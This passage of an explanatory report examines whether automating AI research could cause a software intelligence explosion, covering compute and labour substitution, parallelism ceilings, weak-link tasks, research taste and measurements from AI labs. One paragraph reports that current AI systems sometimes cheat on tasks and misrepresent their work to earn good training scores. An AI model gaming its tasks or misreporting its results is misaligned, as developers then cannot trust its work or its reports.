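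| Data | Observations take time and money | Remains, less so where computers can check results | Trends in data supply |
| Length of training runs | Long experiments delay the next step | Remains, with partial ways round it | Current practice |
| Steps that must follow one another | Extra people can't shorten the sequence | Remains | Reasoning, no measurements |
| Tasks that resist automation | – | Remain until AI can do them | Economic models |
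| Judging which results matter | Experts often back the wrong idea | Uncertain | Interviews and early tests |

### Limits that come from people

Automation would most clearly remove the shortage of researchers. But every copy of an AI researcher needs compute, which is also needed for experiments, training runs and serving paying customers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat the compute that runs AI researchers as a separate input, which can run short even when other inputs do not.

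Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In ten interviews, limited compute came up as a reason for companies to keep their best research systems to themselves. One researcher guessed that $100,000 of compute might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. At those prices, a company would want to run as many automated researchers as its chips allowed.

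Automation would also remove most of the delay from education. New copies of an AI can start with the same knowledge and context as existing ones, and they can share code and experiment logs without onboarding, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

Whether AI would escape narrow specialisation is less certain. The burden of knowledge comes from the limits of human minds, and Aghion and colleagues think it may not restrain an AI that can understand much more of human knowledge than any person can. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, suggests that drawing on so many subjects could be an essential advantage of AI. He cites GNoME, an AI system that searches for new materials, as an early sign. But GNoME works within a single subject, so it is weak evidence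 that AI will connect distant ones.

If AI does escape the burden of knowledge, past estimates of β are too high for automated research. Part of the difficulty they measure would come from how hard it has become for people to master a field, and automation would remove that part. A lower β means a higher r. But none of the estimates separates this difficulty from that of finding new ideas once the easier ones are taken, so the size of the correction is unknown.

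Scientists also overlook good work because they can't read everything. AI can read far more papers, but a million AI researchers would produce far more results than any human field. Trammell argues that that many researchers are useful only if they make different plans, learn from one another's results and spread out across the promising directions. Progress would then be limited by how well they coordinate rather than by how much each can read.

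The similarity of AI copies would make coordination harder. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects developers to make the copies more varied eventually, because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains. He offers no evidence that future training methods will achieve this.

AI systems don't need academic jobs or citations, so they have no reason to choose safe projects to protect a career, as human researchers may do. Presumably they also won't leave a company to start a competitor. But they learn from whatever their training rewards, and may find ways to get a good score without making a discovery. Chan and colleagues report that today's systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Developers have more control over this problem than over human career incentives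 because they design the training, but they have to notice it first.

### Compute for experiments

Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 of Field and colleagues' 25 interviews. Some researchers saw it as an engineering problem that developers could solve by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

For a software intelligence explosion, which by definition gets no additional hardware, the question is whether labour can make up for a lack of compute. Better researchers might choose experiments more carefully, or learn what they need from small ones. But if every promising idea eventually needs a large test, extra researchers will end up waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu build this into the idea production equation by making research effort E depend on both inputs:

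E = (γ · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

X is compute for experiments, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. In Tadepalli's model, σ described research tasks instead. The next table assumes both inputs start at 1 with equal weight, then labour grows 1,000-fold while compute stays fixed.

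| σ | Increase in research effort | Most that extra labour can achieve | Condition for a software intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | Ideas get easier to find |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | Ideas get easier to find |
| 1 | 32 times | No maximum | r above 2 |
| 2.58 | 330 times | No maximum | r above 1 |

When σ is below 1, research effort approaches a maximum however much labour a company adds. Progress can then keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could cause an intelligence explosion without any automation.

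When σ is exactly 1, more labour always helps, but r has to exceed 1/(1−γ), where γ is the weight on compute. Ho and Whitfill set γ at 0.67, which puts the threshold at about 3, higher than any of their central estimates of r. The usual condition, r above 1, is enough only when σ is above 1.

#### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to price changes. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages and a company responds by using 2 percent more compute per employee, σ is 2. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimate is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour and compute look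 like good substitutes.

A second model counts experiments instead of compute. To find out whether an improvement works in a leading model, researchers may have to test it at close to that model's size, so a useful experiment needs more compute as leading models grow. The number of these experiments that a company can run is

N = x · X / T

where T is the compute that trains the leading model and x reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. If they can rely on experiments a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. With N in place of X, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, additional researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

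The same company behaviour can support both conclusions. In a hypothetical example, compute becomes 10 times cheaper while wages stay the same, leading models become 100 times larger, and a company buys 50 times as much compute per employee.

| What the company buys | Change in price | Change in amount per employee | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Falls 10-fold | Rises 50-fold | 1.7 |
| Experiments near the size of leading models | Rises 10-fold | Falls by half | 0.3 |

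The company responded strongly to a lower price for compute. When the price of experiments rose tenfold, it cut back on them by only half, which suggests that it couldn't easily replace them with labour.

#### Which estimate to believe

Both estimates use rough data. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training, a ratio The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of possible frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their staff numbers also include people outside research, and many of their wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

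They repeated both estimates with different data:

| Data | σ for compute and labour | σ for frontier experiments and labour |
|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but in the last row even the first model gives a σ below 1, though only by about one standard error. Even if that estimate is right, extra labour could still raise research effort up to about 300-fold, assuming equal weights.

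The first model has better data behind it, but if it were correct, adding the size of leading models to the calculation should not have changed the result. Instead, the estimate went from good substitutes to near-perfect complements. It would be hard to justify picking either figure, and σ may not be constant. In a discussion of the paper, Whitfill agreed with a reader that σ could change over time, which matters because an automated workforce would be far larger than any in the data.

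On fixed hardware, leading models would stop using more training compute, so each experiment would stop needing more compute. But the number of experiments would also stay fixed, and with a σ near zero, that number determines the pace of research. Raising x would ease this limit. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases and might learn to do it better. If AI researchers kept improving at this, the number of useful experiments would grow without new chips.

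### Data and the length of training runs

Data came up as a limit in five of Field and colleagues' interviews. One researcher said that it "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you." According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for AI systems that are more capable than they are.

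In mathematics and coding, developers have partly solved the shortage of data by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. Much of AI research suits this method because an agent can change some code, run it and measure the result. Biology depends more on slow and expensive experiments in the physical world. A shortage of data is therefore less likely to stop AI from getting better at AI research than at other sciences.

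Training runs take time as well as compute. The largest can take three months or more, so a developer that trains each generation from scratch, one after another, can complete about four a year, however fast its researchers think. Chan and colleagues mention two ways around this. A developer can keep improving an existing model through post-training, or use more efficient methods to reach a given level of ability sooner. If training becomes twice as efficient, though, the developer can halve the length of the run or use the gain to train a better model, but it can't get the full benefit of both. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much these delays would slow progress.

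### How many researchers can work at once

A second factory can copy the first and double the output, but a second research team that copies the first adds almost nothing. The idea production equation accounts for such overlap through λ but sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell finds the lack of a limit implausible.

He imagines a robot factory that adds more and more of today's engineers to try to double its productivity within ten minutes. The engineers would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times. No number of engineers could finish those steps in ten minutes.

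He therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at once. Part of the ceiling comes from experiments whose steps have to happen in order. More chips let a developer run more experiments side by side, but each experiment still takes as long unless the chips get faster. The rest comes from the difficulty of dividing up the work and combining the results. A developer can't avoid the ceiling by testing every possible model at once. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, far too many to store.

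Better tools can raise the ceiling. An accurate simulator would let the engineers test many changes to the factory in parallel, and software for coordinating teams of AI agents lets one project use more compute. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". He expects a large one-time gain when AI takes over from people, because copies of a model share knowledge easily. After that, the outcome depends on how quickly the ceiling rises.

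A simplified version of his argument fits into the idea production equation. Suppose the automated workforce grows in proportion to software quality A, and the ceiling in proportion to A^p. Once the workforce reaches the ceiling, the relative growth rate of A is proportional to A^(pλ−β). If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5, so without a ceiling, progress would accelerate.

| Rise in the ceiling when software improves by 1% | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
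|---|---|
| 1% | 87% |
| 0.8% | 95% |
| 0.67% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 107% |
| 0% | 132% |

If the ceiling rises as fast as the workforce, it makes no difference. If it rises somewhat more slowly, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If it rises less than 1/r times as fast as the workforce (two-thirds in this example), each doubling takes longer than the last. An r above 1 would therefore no longer be enough to produce an explosion on fixed inputs, though an r below 1 would still rule one out.

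Trammell thinks human fields usually ran short of researchers before they reached the ceiling, so past data provide little evidence about p. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. The point at which extra agents stop helping would show where the ceiling is, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast it can rise. Until someone runs such experiments, his argument is a reason to doubt confident forecasts in either direction. He thinks automating research will probably still produce a technological explosion.

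### Tasks that resist automation

Aghion and colleagues model research as many tasks that depend on one another, so that the weakest link holds back the whole chain. Research effort is

E = (average of Xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ below 0

where Xᵢ is the amount of work on task i. The further ρ is below zero, the less a surplus of work on one task makes up for a shortage on another.

Suppose research consists of ten equally important tasks, with one person on each, and ρ is −1. AI takes over nine of the tasks and does 1,000 times as much work on each as a person did. If the tenth person carries on alone, research effort rises 9.9-fold. If the other nine people join the tenth, that task gets ten times as much work and research effort rises 92-fold. The next table extends the example to other shares of automation, again assuming that everyone moves to the remaining tasks.

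| Share of tasks automated | Increase in effort if AI does 1,000 times as much work per task | Increase if AI does a million times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 92 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 917 times | 9,900 times |
| 100% | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

With half of the tasks automated, making AI a thousand times more productive barely speeds up research. In Benjamin Jones's model, making machines 1 percent better speeds up research by 1 percent times their share of the research budget, or 0.3 percent if that share is 30 percent. The share shrinks as machines improve at a fixed set of tasks. If AI does half of the tasks 100 times as cost-effectively as people, and ρ is −1, AI takes only 9 percent of the budget. A further 1 percent improvement then speeds up research by 0.09 percent.

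A single round of automation therefore gives research a boost that fades as ideas get harder to find. If AI instead takes over a tenth of the remaining human tasks every year, the same number of people can concentrate on ever fewer tasks. With a ρ of −1, research effort then grows by about 23 percent a year, as long as AI keeps up with the tasks it has taken over. In Aghion and colleagues' model, this makes exponential growth faster but not explosive. Growth explodes only if AI takes over every task, or if tasks are easier to substitute for one another than the weak-link model assumes.

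Economic history partly supports the idea of weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) notes that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Computers calculate extremely fast, but people still decide which hypothesis to test. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary study of the US economy, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that the productivity of machines at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. Automating a task therefore helps mainly because machines improve faster than people do, and that benefit takes years to build up. AI research has far fewer physical tasks than the whole economy, so its weak links may be easier to remove.

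In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough. The example with a ρ of −1 shows what "fast enough" can mean if each doubling of software quality automates a fixed share of the remaining human tasks, AI always keeps up with its own tasks, λ is 0.6, and β is 0.4.

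| Share of remaining human tasks automated per doubling | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|
| 10% | 116% |
| 21% | 100% |
| 30% | 86% |

Some tasks always remain for humans in this example, but progress accelerates if each doubling automates more than 21 percent of them. Unlike with steady automation, the pace of automation rises with the pace of progress. Tadepalli's condition for capability is similar.

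Davidson and colleagues' simulation covers more than software. Advances in one sector help research in others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In the simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Since this growth can pay for more hardware, the result doesn't apply directly to an explosion on fixed compute. Chan and colleagues add that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

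Some weak links would remain even if AI did everything, because a superintelligent engineer would face the same physical laws as a human one. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while the laws of thermodynamics have kept gains in power plants modest.

### Judging which results matter

In 15 of Field and colleagues' interviews, researchers distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Many described the missing ability as creativity. Two thought the real difficulty was validation, since AI can produce plenty of ideas but has trouble telling good ones from bad. A doctoral student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while AI models tend to learn what is typical.

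A researcher at a leading AI company was more optimistic, expecting human time to stop being a major constraint once models could evaluate their own answers. Company researchers generally saw a clearer path to automated research than academics did. They know more about the newest systems, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join such companies. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the sample wasn't random, and all the interviews predate the models of 2026.

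*What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving AI by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), still describes judgement as a central difficulty. A system has to choose which part of itself to change and then find out whether the change helped. Misleading feedback can make errors build up from one round to the next. Liu and colleagues also warn that a system can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself.

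Newer evidence suggests that AI has caught up with people on part of this problem. *TasteVal* (2026) measures experimental taste, the ability to choose experiments that yield a lot of progress for the compute they use. On eight AI research tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt by any of 24 human experts. Better taste would therefore also ease the shortage of compute for experiments.

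*TasteVal* applies this result to an economic model of the feedback loop. In that model, an explosion requires research effort to rise by about 15.4 percent with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability. Reports of how much AI helps researchers imply a rise of only about 9 percent, but that figure leaves out taste. At the recent rate, better taste raises the progress from each unit of experimental compute by about 15 percent per point, doubling it every 4.6 points. If half of all research spending went on experiments that AI directs, taste would add about 7.5 percentage points, and the total would just exceed the threshold.

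That calculation assumes that research taste will keep improving at its recent rate, and *TasteVal* doesn't measure every component of it. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study seem to have misread small experiments. AI researchers that did the same would need to run more large ones, so compute would limit them sooner.

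## What automating parts of research has done so far

Drug companies automated a large part of their research decades before language models existed. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012) report that new chemical methods in the 1980s and 1990s let one chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. From the mid-1990s, machines cut the cost of testing a collection of molecules against a disease-related protein about tenfold. But the decline in drug approvals per dollar that Thorstad cites continued. Between 1950 and 2010, approvals per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending halved about every nine years.

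### Why cheaper screening didn't make drugs cheaper to develop

The decline began long before the automation, and it might have been worse without cheaper screening. Scannell and colleagues propose several causes. A new drug has to improve on older ones still sold as cheap generics, so every success makes the next one harder. They consider this more important than a shortage of undiscovered drugs. Regulators also demanded more safety evidence over time, and companies tended to add staff and money without asking whether this helped.

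Their last explanation is that companies trusted the new methods too much. A molecule that binds strongly to one protein in a dish may do nothing for a patient, and most drugs that enter clinical trials fail.

For example, suppose a company screens many molecules and develops the one with the highest score. The last column gives that molecule's average quality in patients, in standard deviations above a typical molecule, assuming scores and quality are both normally distributed.

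| Molecules screened | Correlation between the screen and results in patients | Quality of the chosen molecule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 1.54 |

Screening ten times as many molecules helps about as much as raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6. If the correlation falls to 0.4, the company ends up with a worse molecule despite screening ten times as many. In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley similarly concluded that a change of 0.1 in the correlation could offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the amount of screening.

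AI developers have the same problem when tests in small models poorly predict results in large ones. But they can find out within months whether a result holds in a large model, while finding out whether a drug works often takes a decade.

Drug research has since recovered somewhat. In *Breaking Eroom's Law*, Ringel, Scannell and colleagues (2020) found that approvals per dollar had been rising since about 2010, and attributed much of the rise to better information about which proteins to target. US regulators approved about 50 new drugs a year between 2018 and 2024, roughly twice as many as in the 2000s, although spending rose too. Many of these drugs treat rare diseases or particular cancers, for which companies can often run smaller trials. If Ringel and colleagues are right, choosing better targets raised productivity more than testing more molecules did.

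### AI in the natural sciences

Scientists who use AI publish far more than those who don't, according to Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. Their study, which *Nature* later published, covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and had experts check a sample. The model identified 310,957 such papers, 0.75 percent of the total. Most of the period predates today's language models, so the results mainly concern older methods, such as programs that classify images.

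Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Teams that used AI were smaller, mostly because they had fewer junior members.

These differences don't show how much AI helped, because scientists choose whether to use it. Those with more money, better data or more collaborators may be more likely to adopt it and would have published more anyway. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and still found an advantage for those who used AI, but the two groups could still have differed later in their careers.

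The way AI users are counted could also exaggerate the gap. If one AI paper makes a scientist an AI user, and each paper has a 0.75 percent chance of being an AI paper, a scientist with 3 papers has about a 2 percent chance of being classed as a user, and one with 30 papers has about a 20 percent chance. Prolific scientists would then be overrepresented among AI users even if AI had no effect.

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by using software to place papers on similar subjects close together in an abstract space, then calculating how widely a sample of papers spread out. AI papers were spread 4.63 percent less widely than other papers. This narrowing appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of the 200-plus subfields. Papers that cited the same AI work also engaged 22 percent less with one another.

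The study describes this as AI shrinking the range of topics scientists study. But the 4.63 percent is the difference between AI papers and other papers, and AI papers make up too little of the literature to have narrowed science much overall. The narrowing could matter more as adoption spreads. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in data-rich areas, and that a topic's popularity or funding made almost no difference. If automated AI researchers also stayed in data-rich areas, the field of AI would be more likely to level off the way single topics in other sciences have.

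In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a newer study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain who work with current AI systems. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking.

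Progress can speed up even as the backlog grows. A laboratory might come up with ten hypotheses a month and test all ten. If AI raises these numbers to 13 and 11, the backlog grows by two a month, but the laboratory tests 10 percent more than before. It can also choose from a longer list, which helps if it can tell which hypotheses are most promising. The survey shows where scientists feel pressure, but it can't show how much faster they make discoveries.

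### Proofs of old conjectures

In theoretical computer science, AI has solved problems that experts had worked on for decades. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. One such problem is splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8 percent of the maximum. The conjecture implies that no efficient method can guarantee more unless P equals NP.

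On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The determinant and the permanent of a square table of numbers add up the same products, but the determinant gives some of them a minus sign. The proofs show that the permanent, unlike the determinant, can't be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this the most important result of the year in his field, "for now".

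These proofs, of problems that had gone unsolved for decades, are strong evidence that a stalled field isn't necessarily exhausted. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said its proof introduces a completely new construction. So the researchers' own limits were at least part of what had held up progress. But we can't infer from a few solved problems how quickly difficulty rises after the next ones, and people had already chosen these problems and stated them precisely.

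Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. Both results have versions for Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. Suppose one in 10,000 attempted proofs is correct. A system that makes 30,000 attempts has a 95 percent chance of producing at least one correct proof, and a perfect checker will identify it. If the checker also accepted 1 percent of the wrong attempts, it would pass about 300 wrong proofs along with an average of three correct ones. Extra attempts help much less when someone has to sort through the results, as drug companies do in clinical trials.

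AI research falls somewhere in between, because checking an improvement takes compute and small tests can mislead. The recent proofs show what AI can do when checking takes almost no effort, so AI research should benefit most where improvements are easiest to check.

Even in mathematics, where the software Lean can check proofs, it can't decide whether a theorem is interesting or explain it to other mathematicians. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its recent editions. Its public list for 2027, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, had reached 1,665 by November 2026. If each paper needs three reviews, reviewers have to write about 5,000 reviews instead of 2,400.

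The increase came despite a new limit of five submissions per author. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee blames AI for making it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors must now submit a video of one of them explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, so reviewing could become faster too, but for now AI that can prove theorems has given people more to read and judge.

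### More code in AI research

Anthropic and OpenAI both published measurements of their own research in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the share of the company's AI research that Claude, its AI system, led, which was about 26 percent in August. Chan and colleagues describe AI-led work as work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, and put the share at 1 percent in March.

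A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its research. The company extracted about 15,000 research tasks from internal records, messages and documents from July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. For more than 90 percent of the work, Claude either worked closely with people or took the lead, but it did none of it fully autonomously.

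Having one Claude model grade another's work could introduce errors. Claude's share of the work also doesn't directly measure how much faster research goes. If the 26 percent that Claude led took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The real effect could be larger because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller because people have to supervise it.

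OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays of activity for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, though their compute had also grown. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise less than these measures because other parts of research will limit it.

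An interruption at OpenAI gives some evidence about what that limit might be. In August, new security rules restricted work on its most advanced models, and the computing hardware assigned to them fell by 59 percent in a week. Teams quickly moved most of the freed hardware to other models. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, as we'd expect if hardware was scarcer than ideas worth testing. But keeping hardware busy is easy, and the figures don't measure how useful those experiments were.

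#### From code to research

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Mentat's *The lab that wants a brake* reports that Anthropic itself called the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain.

In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) estimates what the increase means for research. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model gives

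increase in research output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Writing more code raises research output less than proportionally because thinking, planning and communicating don't speed up with it. The estimated rise in output barely changes under different assumptions about how easily coding and other work can substitute for each other. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If the same task now takes 1.83 times as many lines, the eightfold increase in code shrinks to 4.4-fold and the rise in research output to about 2.1-fold.

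AI also makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before, such as a polished display for a minor project. Kwa suggests 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate, though others at METR disagree with his conclusions.

Speeding up researchers doesn't speed up AI progress by the same amount, because research also needs compute. This table uses different estimates of how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. The last column assumes that a given percentage increase in their speed has the same effect no matter how fast they already work.

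| Speed-up of researchers needed to double progress | Source of the estimate | Overall speed-up if researchers produce 2.8 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | Kwa, using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt | 1.8 times |
| 5 times | Redwood Research | 1.6 times |
| 8 times | AI Futures Project's model, according to Redwood Research | 1.4 times |
| 40 times | Anthropic, as Redwood Research interprets it | 1.2 times |

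The last three estimates come from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which is very sceptical of the 40-fold figure. Depending on which estimate is right, eight times as much code means AI progress is 20 to 80 percent faster.

AI users report a similar gap between speed and value. In a survey by METR (2026), the median answers were that AI had made people three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. These answers may be too high. In METR's earlier experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

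Anthropic has also tested AI on research itself. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine AI agents worked on an AI safety problem for a combined 800 hours and closed 97 percent of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. The problem had a clear score, which suits AI. Claude is also getting better at some research decisions. Anthropic compared the next steps that Claude and human researchers chose at difficult points in real projects, and Claude's choice was at least as good 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

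### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides better evidence about overall progress and is the source of the estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including test results for unreleased models. They compared the current pace with that between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3-fold or threefold.

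The estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Or its models may be less tuned to the tests than competitors' models.

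If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, as METR guesses, AI added about 0.8 and other causes added 0.2. If the pace rose only to 1.4, the lower estimate, AI added about 0.3. The main estimate fits the view that researchers need to work only a few times faster to double progress, while the lower one fits estimates that they need to work much faster than that.

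A faster pace doesn't by itself show that AI is speeding up its own development. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time models trained to reason at length appeared. AI agents could do little research then, so a new training method is a more likely cause. METR's baseline begins just before that earlier acceleration, so the recent acceleration appears to be in addition to it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the recent acceleration either.

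Whether the new pace will last is less clear. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that one large jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, could explain the results for released models taken alone. Results for unreleased models make a lasting change of pace more likely. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from fully checking these conclusions. Much of the public evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI tends to do best.

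Globaia reports that the acceleration came mainly from AI helping human researchers. AI working alone couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life". METR has therefore measured what happens when AI assists with research, while the largest predicted accelerations depend on AI taking over all of it.

### How far AI is from sustaining its own progress

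AI can double the pace of research without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. Companies are still adding staff and compute, and Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if they stopped. Their condition for this is

(effect of past advances on further progress) + (effect of AI ability on research × effect of software on AI ability) > 1

Each effect is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. In the idea production equation, the first term is 1 − β, where β is the difficulty parameter, so the second term has to exceed β.

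Research productivity rises by roughly 9 percent for each point a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but a self-sustaining acceleration would need 15 percent. A model ten points better therefore makes research about 2.4 times as productive, short of the 4 times needed. At the current rate, AI's help offsets about 60 percent of the growing difficulty of research. If companies stopped adding compute and people, software progress would still slow down, but only about 40 percent as sharply as it would without AI.

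Cunningham and colleagues find ample evidence that this effect has been growing. Their figure leaves out the skill of choosing experiments. *TasteVal* covers that skill and finds that the progress the best AI systems get from each unit of experimental compute has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A coding agent ran every experiment in the same way, so the improvement came from choosing and interpreting experiments, not from writing more code.

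The calculation in which this skill pushes the total over the threshold assumes full automation. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, *TasteVal* finds that progress sustains itself only when the assumed returns to better researchers are in the upper half of the plausible range and experiments take no more than about 30 percent of spending. Compute took up a much larger share than that of OpenAI's research budget in 2024. A company that divides its budget similarly could use AI to greatly speed up its research and still need to hire more people and buy more hardware to maintain that pace.

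## Where an acceleration would stop

Even a self-sustaining acceleration would have to end. People who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau both accept this, but they disagree about how capable AI could become before growth slows and how soon that would happen.

World population has already gone through something similar. For most of history, more people produced more inventions, and better technology could feed more people, so the growth rate rose. The 1960 population model that Thorstad uses as a warning came from the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who fitted a curve to 24 historical estimates. Population was then doubling about every 30 years. Shendruk (2026) recounts in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the curve implied a doubling every five years by 2016, a doubling every six months by the end of 2025, and an infinite population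 on 13 November 2026.

A historian quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) considers the model's population projections fairly accurate until about 1993. By then people had chosen to have fewer children, which the formula didn't allow for, even though the world hadn't run out of food or space. A feedback loop can therefore stop far below any physical limit, and a good fit to past data gives little warning that it will.

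### An explosion with a ceiling

A ceiling turns the feedback equation for automated research into an S-curve without removing the explosion. This version is an illustration, because nobody knows the value of K:

dA/dt = c · A^1.39 · (1 − A/K)

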